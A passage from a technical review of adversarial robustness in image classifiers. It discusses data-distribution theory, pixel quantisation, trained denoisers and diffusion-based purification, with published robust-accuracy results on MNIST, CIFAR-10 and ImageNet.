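If a score is a weighted sum of evenly spread values, rounding does not reduce the average damage an attack can do. Real networks are more complicated, so rounding could help or hurt them somewhat, but this calculation gives no reason to expect a large gain.

### Two models of the data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved how much the data distribution matters. They compared two artificial classification problems that are equally easy without an attacker. In both, the label y is +1 or −1 and each input has d values.

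In the Gaussian model, one class is centred on a point θ and the other on −θ. The coordinates of θ are around 1 in size, and each example is its class centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Even if σ is as large as a constant times d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

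Robust learning takes more examples. For ε up to 1/4, averaging about ε²√d examples is enough, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can manage with many fewer:

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

Here n is the number of examples needed, and c and c′ are constants. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm and every kind of classifier, so even a larger network needs at least that many examples.

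The proof works because a few noisy examples give only a rough estimate of θ. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by as much as this estimate can cancel it. New examples from both classes then look the same to anyone who has only the training data.

With ε held constant, the number of examples needed grows with √d, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The actual number of examples also depends on ε and the constants. With d = 10,000, σ = 6 and every coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1, a classifier learned from one example is right about 99.7% of the time on clean inputs. If an attacker can move every value by 0.25, its accuracy falls to about 28%. Averaging five examples raises accuracy under attack to about 99%. For comparison, ε²√d is 6.25 in this case.

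However, more data may not remove the loss of clean accuracy. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and ordinary linear classifiers on clean data from a Gaussian model. As the amount of data grows, the gap between the two classifiers first widens and eventually closes if ε is smaller than the coordinates of the class centres, but only widens if ε is larger.

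The Bernoulli model replaces the Gaussian noise with random flips. Every value is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for an accurate linear classifier. But here the learner can put a thresholding step T in front of it, which turns every value of at least 0 into +1 and every other value into −1. For any perturbation δ within a budget ε below 1,

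$$x_i = +1:\;\; x_i + \delta_i \ge 1-\varepsilon > 0 \qquad\qquad x_i = -1:\;\; x_i + \delta_i \le -1+\varepsilon < 0$$

The sign of every value survives, so T(x + δ) = x, and the classifier needs no extra examples to be robust.

Suppose there are 10,000 values and each agrees with its class's pattern 58% of the time, so that τ = 0.08. A linear classifier learned from one example is right about 99.5% of the time. Without thresholding, an attacker who moves every value by 0.05 reduces this to below 1%. With thresholding, accuracy stays at about 99.5% even if the attacker can move every value by 0.99. More data would help the linear classifier, but no linear classifier can be reliably robust in this model for ε above 3τ, which is 0.24 here.

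Thresholding doesn't rescue the Gaussian model, because the lower bound covers every classifier, including one with a thresholding step.

### Thresholding filters in a real network

MNIST resembles the Bernoulli model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Schmidt and colleagues therefore replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with two fixed filters:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x-(1-\varepsilon))$$

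The network can threshold the picture by subtracting the second filter's output from the first. With ε = 0.3, any pixel value up to 0.3 gives 0 in both filters. Any value from 0.7 upwards gives a difference of exactly 0.4, because the pixel value cancels out. The difference changes only for values between 0.3 and 0.7, which an attacker cannot reach from a pure black or white pixel.

They trained networks with and without these filters on random subsets of MNIST of different sizes, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. The networks with filters needed significantly fewer examples to reach a given robust accuracy, and even with ordinary training they came close to the best robust accuracy of the time at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, thresholding filters made no significant difference.

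Schmidt and colleagues point out that the original network could have learned these filters, so fixing them only reduces its capacity. The filters still helped, because they gave the network knowledge about the data that it would otherwise have had to learn. This matters for the view that preprocessing takes over part of the network's work, because what the experiment showed was that the network needed fewer training examples.

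Adversarial training can also teach a network to threshold its input. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST networks used only three of the 32 filters in the first layer. Each had a single nonzero weight, so together with the ReLU it did little more than threshold the picture. When Mądry and colleagues added such features by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test picture. The contrast with the result at ε = 0.1 suggests that fixed filters can be enough against a modest attack, but they are not a general replacement for adversarial training.

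### Rounding in front of adversarially trained networks

Chen and colleagues tested quantisation on five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and GTSRB (photographs of 43 German traffic signs). They put the rounding step in front of adversarially trained networks and attacked the whole model with BPDA. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Budget | No rounding | 2 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels | 32 levels |
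|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.72% | 97.32% | – | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 71.53% | 66.52% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.50% | 34.30% | 46.80% | 47.11% | 47.20% |
| Traffic signs | 8/255 | 74.34% | 55.55% | 74.46% | 75.66% | 75.45% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 5.20% | 11.90% | 12.90% | 11.80% | 8.40% |

Rounding to two levels helped on MNIST and hurt on Fashion-MNIST, although the images have the same size and format. Images of clothes have large areas of mid-grey, and turning these black or white loses information. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, rounding to two levels sharply reduced both robust and clean accuracy. Clean accuracy fell from 87.25% to 74.59% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.11% to 68.43% on the traffic signs. Finer rounding hardly affected clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy by less than two points.

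The larger gain on ImageNet was for a much weaker network, which had been through ensemble adversarial training but had only 5.20% robust accuracy under a ten-step attack. Rounding also helped more when networks had no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of only 2/255, an ordinary network had 4.20% robust accuracy, and ordinary retraining on pictures with eight levels raised this to 28.13%. Adversarial training seems to already provide much of the protection that rounding gives a fragile network.

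Retraining the robust CIFAR-10 network on images with rounded pixel values hardly changed its results. With 32 levels, robust accuracy was 47.13% after adversarial retraining, so the original network's lack of training on rounded images does not alone explain why the gain from rounding is small.

### Levels chosen to fit the data

Evenly spaced levels do not depend on where the pixel values lie, so Chen and colleagues tried two ways of using the training pictures to choose a codebook, which is a list of allowed values. For colour pictures, each entry was a whole colour rather than a value for a single channel.

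The first method picks the most common colour, removes all pixels within a distance r of it, and repeats until the codebook is full. Removing nearby pixels keeps the chosen colours apart. The second, k-medoids, looks for k colours that minimise the total distance from the pixels to their nearest chosen colours.

On Fashion-MNIST, the first method gave the same results as ordinary rounding to two levels, which lowered robust accuracy by 5 points compared with no rounding. K-medoids raised it by 2.1 points, to 73.63%. After adversarial retraining, robust accuracy was 74.32% and clean accuracy was 87.58%, both higher than for the original network. A well-placed threshold can therefore noticeably improve robustness on greyscale pictures, if the result holds under better attacks.

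Photographs did not benefit in the same way. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 300 colours was 46.90% for the first method and 46.68% for k-medoids, both slightly lower than with 32 evenly spaced levels. On ImageNet, using 500 colours raised robust accuracy from the same 5.20% baseline to 16.00%.

They also adversarially retrained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with 50 colours. It reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures but less than 50% on the test pictures. Again, the network had enough capacity but generalised poorly to new pictures, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that a lack of data limits robust learning.

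### How far apart the clusters must be

Chen and colleagues proved that a codebook can work under certain conditions. They assume that every pixel starts as one of a few true colours, at least Γ apart, and that noise then moves it by at most Γ/8. The codebook method finds each true colour to within a distance ν. If Γ is greater than 16ν, the preprocessor still assigns every pixel to the right colour after an attack of up to 5ν.

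For example, let Γ be 96, so that the noise is at most 12, and let ν be 5. If the attacker can move a pixel by 25, the pixel is at most 12 + 25 + 5 = 42 from its own codebook colour and at least 96 − 42 = 54 from any other. Rounding therefore sends it to the right colour, which removes the attack. The network receives the original picture with slightly wrong colours, and has to tolerate an error of 5 in each.

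CIFAR-10 does not have such clusters. Its training pictures contain about 4 million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues found no clear gaps between them. The most crowded colour has about 1.57 million pixels within 8 of it in every channel. Any boundary through a region like that leaves many pixels close enough for an attack to push them across it.

They also counted how many different rounded pictures an attacker can produce from one original. In the median MNIST picture, the attacker can flip only about 47 of the 784 pixels, which still allows 2⁴⁷ combinations, or about 140 trillion. The median CIFAR-10 picture, rounded to 300 colours, allows as many combinations as if the attacker could set 276 of its 1,024 pixels to any of the 300 colours.

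Thermometer encoding also sorts pixel values into a limited number of levels, so Chen and colleagues apply the same argument to it. The argument covers how much an attacker can change, but doesn't prove that each change will fool the network. Adversarial training aims to make the network classify most of the pictures an attacker could produce correctly, and a network that does so can still be robust.

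When there are few combinations, the network can be tested on all of them. Chen and colleagues did this for MNIST with two levels. For each picture, they listed the pixels that an attacker could flip and ran the network on every combination, skipping pictures with more combinations than a set limit of between 2²⁵ and 2³⁰. At ε = 0.1, this proved that 96.43% of the test pictures were safe from any attack. The best certified figure they knew of was 94.18%, from a considerably more complicated method. At ε = 0.3, they had to skip 95.67% of the pictures, so the 97.32% in the table has no such guarantee.

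### The odd result on MNIST

Chen and colleagues also adversarially retrained the MNIST network on thresholded pictures. Robust accuracy was 92.89%, more than four points lower than without retraining, even though retraining should have helped the network adapt to its new inputs. After retraining, their two codebook methods reached 92.80% and 92.20%. All three methods used almost the same two levels, so these results are close to repeats of one experiment, and an unlucky training run is not a good explanation for the drop.

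Retraining may have made the network worse, if thresholding weakened the training attack as thermometer encoding probably did.

The 97.32% may also be too high. Chen and colleagues used a published network from Mądry and colleagues, whose robust MNIST networks had learned their own thresholding filters. Such a filter outputs zero for a black pixel, and its gradient there is also zero. Suppose an attacker can raise a dark grey pixel from 0.3 to 0.6, which would make the preprocessor turn it white. While the preprocessor still turns the pixel black, the filter gives BPDA no gradient to show that raising it would matter. Retraining could change the filters and restore the gradient, making the same attack more effective.

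If this second explanation is right, thresholding may add very little at ε = 0.3. The retrained network's 92.89% is almost the same as the 92.72% without thresholding, as one would expect if the network already thresholds its input. An attack that needs no gradients could help decide between the explanations, but Chen and colleagues report only PGD and BPDA. The 4.6-point gain on MNIST, the clearest success for quantisation combined with adversarial training, is therefore uncertain.

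### Changing the pictures before the attack

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, separated the effect of the data from that of the defence. They altered whole datasets, adversarially trained networks on the altered images and then attacked them. The attacker's budget therefore limited changes to images that had already been altered, whereas with a preprocessor it limits changes made before preprocessing.

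They begin with a mathematical example in which the inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. If the label depends on whether the first coordinate is above 1/2, an attacker can change the answer for a share 2ε of the inputs. With ε = 8/255, that is about 6%. If the label instead depends on whether the sum of all d coordinates is above d/2, the share is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

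For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this is about 92%. In both cases a perfect classifier exists for clean inputs, and a reversible transformation can turn one problem into the other. Such a transformation doesn't change the best possible clean accuracy, but it can greatly change robustness.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment pushed pixel values away from the middle of the range. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a saturation level p, the new value is

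$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At p = 2 the picture stays as it is, and at infinite p every value becomes 0 or 1.

| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
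| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Robust accuracy nearly doubled, and up to level 16 an ordinary network could classify the pictures almost as well as before. But this does not make saturation a good preprocessor, because it can amplify an attacker's changes. At level 8, a value of 0.5 stays at 0.5 while 0.531 becomes 0.75, so an attacker who acts before the saturation can turn a change of 8/255 into one of about 64/255.

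A comparison with Chen and colleagues shows how much it matters whether the attack comes before or after the rounding. Both groups reduced CIFAR-10 to two levels per colour channel and adversarially trained networks on the result, with similar clean accuracy (80.0% and 78.35%). Robust accuracy was 79.7% when the attack came after the rounding, but 38.32% when it came before, as it does for a real preprocessor. The networks and training details differed, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 41 points.

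On MNIST, Ding and colleagues also made the pictures less black and white by blurring the edges of the digits. Clean accuracy stayed at about 99%, but robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 fell steadily, from 98.1% for purely black-and-white digits to 95.1% for the originals and 83.1% for the most blurred. Weak attacks cannot explain the difference, because a method that proves robustness gave the same trend, guaranteeing a robust error of at most 3.00% on black-and-white digits and 37.70% on the originals.

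They repeated the experiment with networks of different widths, and the results are directly relevant to whether simpler inputs reduce the capacity a network needs. The table gives robust accuracy on test images.

| MNIST version | 1/8 width | 1/4 width | 1/2 width | Full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 94.5% | 96.5% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| Original | 87.1% | 89.9% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
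| Blurred (5-pixel filter) | 66.2% | 77.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

On black-and-white digits, the narrowest network scored within a point of a network four times as wide on the original digits. This is good evidence that suitable inputs can reduce the capacity needed for robustness. A thresholding preprocessor could achieve some of this reduction on real MNIST images, because most of their pixels are already close to black or white. The reduction would be smaller than in the table, because an attacker could still flip the grey pixels between black and white.

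On CIFAR-10, by contrast, width remained just as useful after quantisation. Between the narrowest and widest networks, robust accuracy rose by 8.2 points on the original photographs and by 10.5 points on the two-level versions. At every width, robust accuracy was much higher on the two-level versions.

Ding and colleagues could not fully explain why some distributions are easier. Values at 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room, because a pixel can't go below black or above white. But lifting that restriction on two-level CIFAR-10 pictures only changed robust accuracy from 79.7% to 79.4%. The distance between classes also matters, but datasets with the same average distance still differed in robustness. Where pixel values lie relative to possible thresholds probably explains much of the difference for MNIST, but only part of it for photographs.

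Edge detection shows the same pattern. When Ding and colleagues replaced each Fashion-MNIST picture with a black-and-white drawing of its edges, robust accuracy with adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%. Again, the attacker could only alter the drawing. An attacker with access to the original picture could try to create or erase edges.

### How far to trust the small gains on photographs

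Evenly spaced levels gained at most 1.7 points on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 test images, chance alone would not usually produce a difference that large, but a weak attack easily could.

Chen and colleagues used 40 steps of BPDA with a smooth stand-in for the rounding, which they describe as more sophisticated than the identity function. For evenly spaced levels, the choice of stand-in probably made no difference. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and both stand-ins rise with the pixel value, so they give the same sign and therefore the same step. With either one, the attack doesn't account for where the boundaries are or how far pixels jump when they cross one, so it may change pixels that can't cross a boundary. A better attack could search directly over the levels each pixel can reach.

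AutoAttack lowered the measured robustness of a plain network from Mądry and colleagues by three points. The gain here is also smaller than that, so it is weak evidence of any improvement.

A later experiment on a related defence shows that a gain of this size can vanish. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) rounded the output of an early layer in adversarially trained networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, rounding after the first layer raised accuracy from 48.77% to 51.0% against attacks computed on the unrounded network, but accuracy under BPDA was only 48.74%. Rounding at other layers and in a wider network sometimes left gains under BPDA, but at this budget they were mostly below one percentage point.

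Baseline networks have also become more robust. Without rounding, the CIFAR-10 network that Chen and colleagues used had 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.50% robust accuracy under PGD. Stalder and colleagues trained a WRN-28-4, which is fairly small by current standards, to 87.44% clean accuracy and 58.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, without any preprocessor. Better training data and methods have brought gains several times larger than any measured from rounding, and a gain from rounding on the 2018 network may not carry over to a stronger one.

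Later work on input quantisation has not settled the question. Panda and colleagues adversarially trained networks on images with four levels, and they recommend rounding to help networks generalise to attacked data. But if their attacks started from rounded images, as their other results suggest, they gave rounding an advantage that a real attacker would not give it.

*Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (2023) builds on a method that adds Gaussian noise to the picture and then rounds each pixel to one of a few colours. Its defences round in spaces with more dimensions than a single pixel's colour and aim to withstand white-box PGD. Chen and colleagues expect their argument about clusters to extend to groups of pixels, so these defences would need groups that stay well separated even after the attacker has changed every value in them.

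## Denoisers: added to a finished network or trained with it

A trained denoiser learns from many examples how clean photographs look, so it can adapt to what a picture shows, whereas rounding follows the same rule for every picture. But putting a denoiser in front of a network that has already had adversarial training can do a lot of harm.

### What denoisers usually learn from

Training a denoiser T requires pairs of images, one clean and one attacked. T takes the attacked image as input, and training adjusts T's weights to bring its output closer to the clean image. Engineers usually compute the attacks against the classifier F alone. Because F stays fixed, they can reuse the same attacks throughout training, but T isn't trained on attacks aimed at T itself.

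Tests that also leave T out of the attack can make a denoiser look very good. *Corrupting Data to Remove Deceptive Perturbation* (Le, Walker and colleagues, 2022) added random noise to attacked pictures, then passed them through a chain of four denoisers trained to remove such noise. This raised a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 34.43% to 58.94%, but the attacks targeted only the classifier. The baseline was also weak, since the attack budget was only 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and the network from Mądry and colleagues did better than 34.43% even at 8/255. On MNIST, the denoisers lowered the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy on attacked pictures from 95.55% to 93.01%, even though the attacks did not target them.

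The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), which uses the classifier's internal features to guide its training, won a 2017 competition between attacks and defences. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019) later tested it on the competition's five best attacks, and counted a picture as correctly classified only if the defence withstood all five. Its accuracy was 0.04%, and still only 13.4% without the two most damaging attacks.

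### The damage to a robust network

Zhou and colleagues put three denoisers, HGD, APE-G and NRP, in front of a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255. They had trained the classifier with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's predictions for clean and attacked pictures. APE-G is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from clean pictures, and NRP is trained without class labels.

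The classifier alone had 44.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. When a denoiser was added and AutoAttack had full access to both, robust accuracy fell to 16.35% with APE-G, 17.36% with HGD and 18.51% with NRP. Clean accuracy was about 78% with each denoiser, so a test on unmodified images would not have revealed this drop.

The 17.36% accuracy that HGD kept under AutoAttack overstates its robustness. A version of PGD that maximises a ratio of score differences left only 12.66%, although AutoAttack includes an improved form of that attack and should have lowered accuracy at least as much. For APE-G, ordinary PGD was a weaker test than AutoAttack and left 34.94%, so an engineer who relied on PGD alone would have missed much of the loss in accuracy.

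### Why the denoisers did harm

Zhou and colleagues identify two causes, one of which is the training data. When they retrained APE-G and HGD on attacks against the whole model, keeping the original loss functions, both became considerably more robust but were still less robust than the classifier without a denoiser.

The other cause is that a denoiser is a network that an attacker can exploit. When Zhou and colleagues attacked the whole model, the pictures' average distance from the originals rose from 7.51 before denoising to 18.68 after it, so the denoiser had made the pictures worse. They call this the L₁ distance without giving its scale, but 7.51 would fit an average change per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale, where the attacker's limit is 8. If so, the classifier received changes more than twice as large as those it had trained for.

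Some of that distance could be harmless blurring, which would also appear when the denoiser processes a clean picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation. A large distance alone therefore doesn't prove harm, but together with the fall in robust accuracy, it suggests that attackers had found changes the denoiser amplifies.

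### Training the denoiser on attacks against the whole model

The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, JATP, addresses both causes. The classifier stays frozen, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Look for the allowed perturbation that most changes the features inside the whole model. This attack ignores the label, because a denoiser trained on label-based attacks may learn to handle only those particular perturbations.
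2. Run the attacked picture through the denoiser and measure how far the output is from the clean picture.
3. Run the denoised picture through the classifier. Compute a loss that is high if the correct class receives a low probability or any wrong class receives a high one.
4. Compare the classifier's features for this picture with those for the denoised clean picture. Give the difference more weight if the classifier is unsure about the clean picture.
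5. Add up the losses and update only the denoiser's weights.

With x̃ for the attacked picture, the total loss for one picture is

$$-\log p_y \;-\; \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y} p_k\Big) \;+\; 5\,(1-q_y)\,D \;+\; 3\,\|T(\tilde x)-x\|_2$$

Here the p's are the class probabilities for the denoised attacked picture, q_y is the probability of the correct class for the denoised clean picture, and D is the difference in features. The weight on D is 0.5 when q_y is 0.9 and 3.5 when q_y is 0.3.

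JATP, from Zhou and colleagues, reached 43.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 18.51% for NRP. The two denoisers have the same architecture, so the improvement comes from the training method. But the classifier alone reached 44.10%, so JATP removed nearly all the harm NRP caused without improving on the classifier's own robustness.

They also put the trained denoiser in front of three other ResNet-18 classifiers, each adversarially trained with a different method. "Standard" is the method of Mądry and colleagues, MMA is designed to increase the distance from each image to the class boundary, and MART gives more weight to misclassified images. The table gives accuracy under 40 steps of PGD against the whole model.

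| Denoiser | Standard | MMA | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.29% | 43.56% | 48.54% |
| APE-G | 27.35% | 29.02% | 34.34% |
| HGD | 7.86% | 9.09% | 10.97% |
| NRP | 13.71% | 16.56% | 21.32% |
| JATP | 41.65% | 41.73% | 46.75% |
| JATP′ | 43.89% | 42.82% | 48.29% |

JATP lowered each classifier's robust accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points here and raised its clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points. An engineer can make a similar trade-off by changing the settings of TRADES, without adding a denoiser.

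For JATP′, Zhou and colleagues updated the classifier together with the denoiser. They then discarded that classifier and tested the denoiser with the three others, so the results measure how well the denoiser transfers, but not how robust the jointly trained pair would have been. With three attacks on each classifier, the denoiser did slightly better than no denoiser in four of the nine comparisons, by at most 0.76 points. They did not run AutoAttack on this version.

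### Denoising inside the network

Xie and colleagues trained their denoisers and the network together, but they denoised the network's features instead of its input. They had noticed that perturbations too faint to see in an image produce strong activations deep inside the network, often in regions with no relevant content. They therefore added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152 and adversarially trained the whole network on ImageNet.

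Each block smooths the features, passes the result through a small trained layer (a 1×1 convolution) that recombines the channels, and adds this to the original features. The trained layer lets the network decide how much of the smoothing to use. The best version smooths with non-local means, which replaces the features at position i with a weighted average over all positions j in the picture:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

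The weight f is larger for positions with similar features, and C is a normalising constant. The weighted average then cancels isolated noise but keeps patterns that occur in several places.

The attacker had a budget of 16/255 and tried to make the network choose a randomly selected class. This is harder than causing just any error, so the figures are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

| Network | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
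|---|---|---|
| Previous best (Inception v3) | 27.9% | – |
| ResNet-101 | 49.7% | 38.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 41.7% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% |
| Same, without the 1×1 convolutions | 52.1% | 36.8% |

The abstract compares 55.7% with the previous best of 27.9%. Better adversarial training and a different network account for 24.6 points of that difference, and the denoising blocks for 3.2. The gain from the blocks persisted under longer attacks and was still 3.4 points after 2,000 steps. It is slightly larger than the gain from using ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-101.

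The blocks add parameters, so Xie and colleagues also trained a network with "null" blocks, which contain the 1×1 convolution but no smoothing. Several of the denoising versions have exactly as many parameters as the null version, and all of them withstood PGD better. They also did better than a network made deeper with four ordinary residual blocks.

A test with the five competition attacks, at a budget of 32/255, shows more clearly how much the smoothing contributes. Accuracy was 43.1% for the plain network, 44.1% with null blocks and 46.2% with non-local blocks with the same number of parameters, so about two points of the three-point gain came from the smoothing. Simpler filters that take the mean or median of neighbouring features did not clearly improve on null blocks in this test, although they had helped against PGD.

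Smoothing was also harmful when the network could not control it. Without the 1×1 convolutions, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 36.8%, almost five points lower than with no denoising blocks. Training failed completely without the connection that adds back the original features. A preprocessor in front of a finished network has neither safeguard, since the network receives only the cleaned image.

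The blocks also raised clean accuracy from 62.32% to 65.30% with adversarial training, but made almost no difference to it with ordinary training. This suggests that they help a network fit the adversarial training task, rather than only removing perturbations at test time. Of the clean images that each adversarially trained network classified correctly, the share still classified correctly after ten steps of PGD was about 84% without the blocks and 85% with them.

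Later attempts to clean features, such as those by Amini and colleagues and Sridhar and colleagues, have also brought small gains. The non-local operation has become common. Xie and colleagues point out that their best version is equivalent to self-attention, the central operation in transformers, and the leading ImageNet network on RobustBench is a transformer. This doesn't show that such networks are robust because of denoising.

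### Diffusion models as purifiers

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove random noise from pictures. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses one as a preprocessor. It first mixes the input x with Gaussian noise n:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;n$$

The number a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases, so later steps contain less of the picture and more noise. DiffPure usually stops at step 100 of 1,000, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 on the 0-to-255 scale. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and ideally the perturbation too, over many small steps.

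Noise of that size does not necessarily mask a perturbation of 8. In the earlier "frog" example, the noise would typically move the score by only about 0.09, while the attack moves it by 0.96. The defense therefore depends largely on whether the diffusion model removes the perturbation or keeps it as part of the picture.

DiffPure is also difficult to attack properly. To compute the gradient, an attacker has to work back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. The original evaluation used an approximation instead. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, compared several methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

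| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Original evaluation by Nie and colleagues | 71.29% |
| Best previous attack, by Lee and Kim | 51.13% |
| Full gradients, 200 steps, 20 random draws per step | 45.83% |

More steps or draws did not lower the last figure further. BPDA did badly because it treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds this assumption roughly true of JPEG and simple filters, but diffusion purifiers make large changes even to clean images.

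Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, obtained slightly lower figures with exact gradients. Their attack saves only the picture at each denoising step and recomputes the rest, which takes twice as long but keeps memory use constant. They also ran the purifier 50 times on each attacked picture and averaged the results, so that one lucky run would not decide the outcome. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 42.75%, and that of a purifier with a different diffusion model was 35.29%. On only 100 ImageNet pictures at 4/255, DiffPure had 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with the 40.93% and 44.39% that Nie and colleagues had reported.

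AutoAttack is not a reliable test here unless it has the full gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that it tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and uses 200 steps of PGD with 20 random draws and exact gradients as its main test.

### How much of the perturbation a diffusion purifier removes

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a diffusion purifier removes perturbations or mostly confuses the attacker. When they gave the attacker the exact random noise the purifier would use, robust accuracy fell from 47.27% to 16.80%. It fell only to 45.41% when the attacker knew just the noise added at the start, and to 35.25% when the attacker knew just the noise added during the denoising steps.

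A real attacker would not normally know these draws, so 16.80% is not a fair measure of the defence. But it indicates that most of the robustness came from unpredictability and that the purifier was fairly poor at removing perturbations, understandably, since its training had included only random noise.

Adversarial training of the purifier is meant to correct this. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues froze the classifier, as in JATP, and trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) and an autoencoder as purifiers on FGSM attacks. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.57% to 72.85% for the GAN and from 44.73% to 59.18% for the autoencoder.

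Those gains may be real, but the reported accuracy levels look doubtful. In another of their tests, FGSM reduced accuracy with an untuned purifier to 55.08%, but 20 steps of PGD reduced it only to 70.90%, which is a symptom of gradient masking. The symptom disappeared in this case after adversarial training of the purifier, but it remained with a different random transformation.

Lin and colleagues also tried the purifier with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and report higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. They present this as an improvement to the purifier, but the question here is whether the purifier improves the robust classifier. Zhou and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that it does.

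Lin and colleagues found this kind of training too slow for diffusion models. Generating 1,000 images and updating the model took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for the GAN. Their follow-up, *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), instead changes how the diffusion model removes noise.

Li and colleagues found a cheaper way to train the diffusion model itself. An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the random noise n in a picture. Theirs learns to predict the noise plus a share of the adversarial perturbation δ:

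$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| \,n + c_t\,\delta - n_\phi(x_t)\,\big\|^2$$

Here n_φ is the model's prediction from the noisy picture x_t, and c_t shrinks to zero towards the end of denoising, when none of the perturbation should remain. To find δ, the method estimates the clean picture in a single step and runs three steps of PGD against the classifier's output. It keeps one random draw fixed throughout each attack, which avoids averaging over many draws.

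They prove that if this training loss reached zero, a single denoising step would restore the clean picture exactly. In practice it can't reach zero, because the noise permanently destroys some detail. The theorem also doesn't cover new perturbations on which the model does worse than in training. Measured robustness under full gradients rose modestly, from 42.2% to 47.7%, with an uncertainty of about two points on each figure.

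Liu and colleagues used a similar method, but reshaped the adversarial perturbations to be more like Gaussian noise, which diffusion models are trained to remove. Under the same type of strong attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 48.93% to 55.76%. It also became more robust to an attacker who knew the random draws, so the training had made it better at removing perturbations. On ImageNet at 4/255, however, robust accuracy rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%. Liu and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may require larger models and more data, which adversarial training of a classifier also requires.

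### Purifying or training the classifier

Li and colleagues compared their purifier with an adversarially trained classifier. All three defences below use a WRN-70-16 classifier, but the two with a purifier use one that had only ordinary training. The ℓ₁ budget limits the sum of all changes to the picture, and the ℓ₂ budget limits their Euclidean length.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ₁, 12 | ℓ₂, 1 |
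|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| Adversarially trained purifier | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

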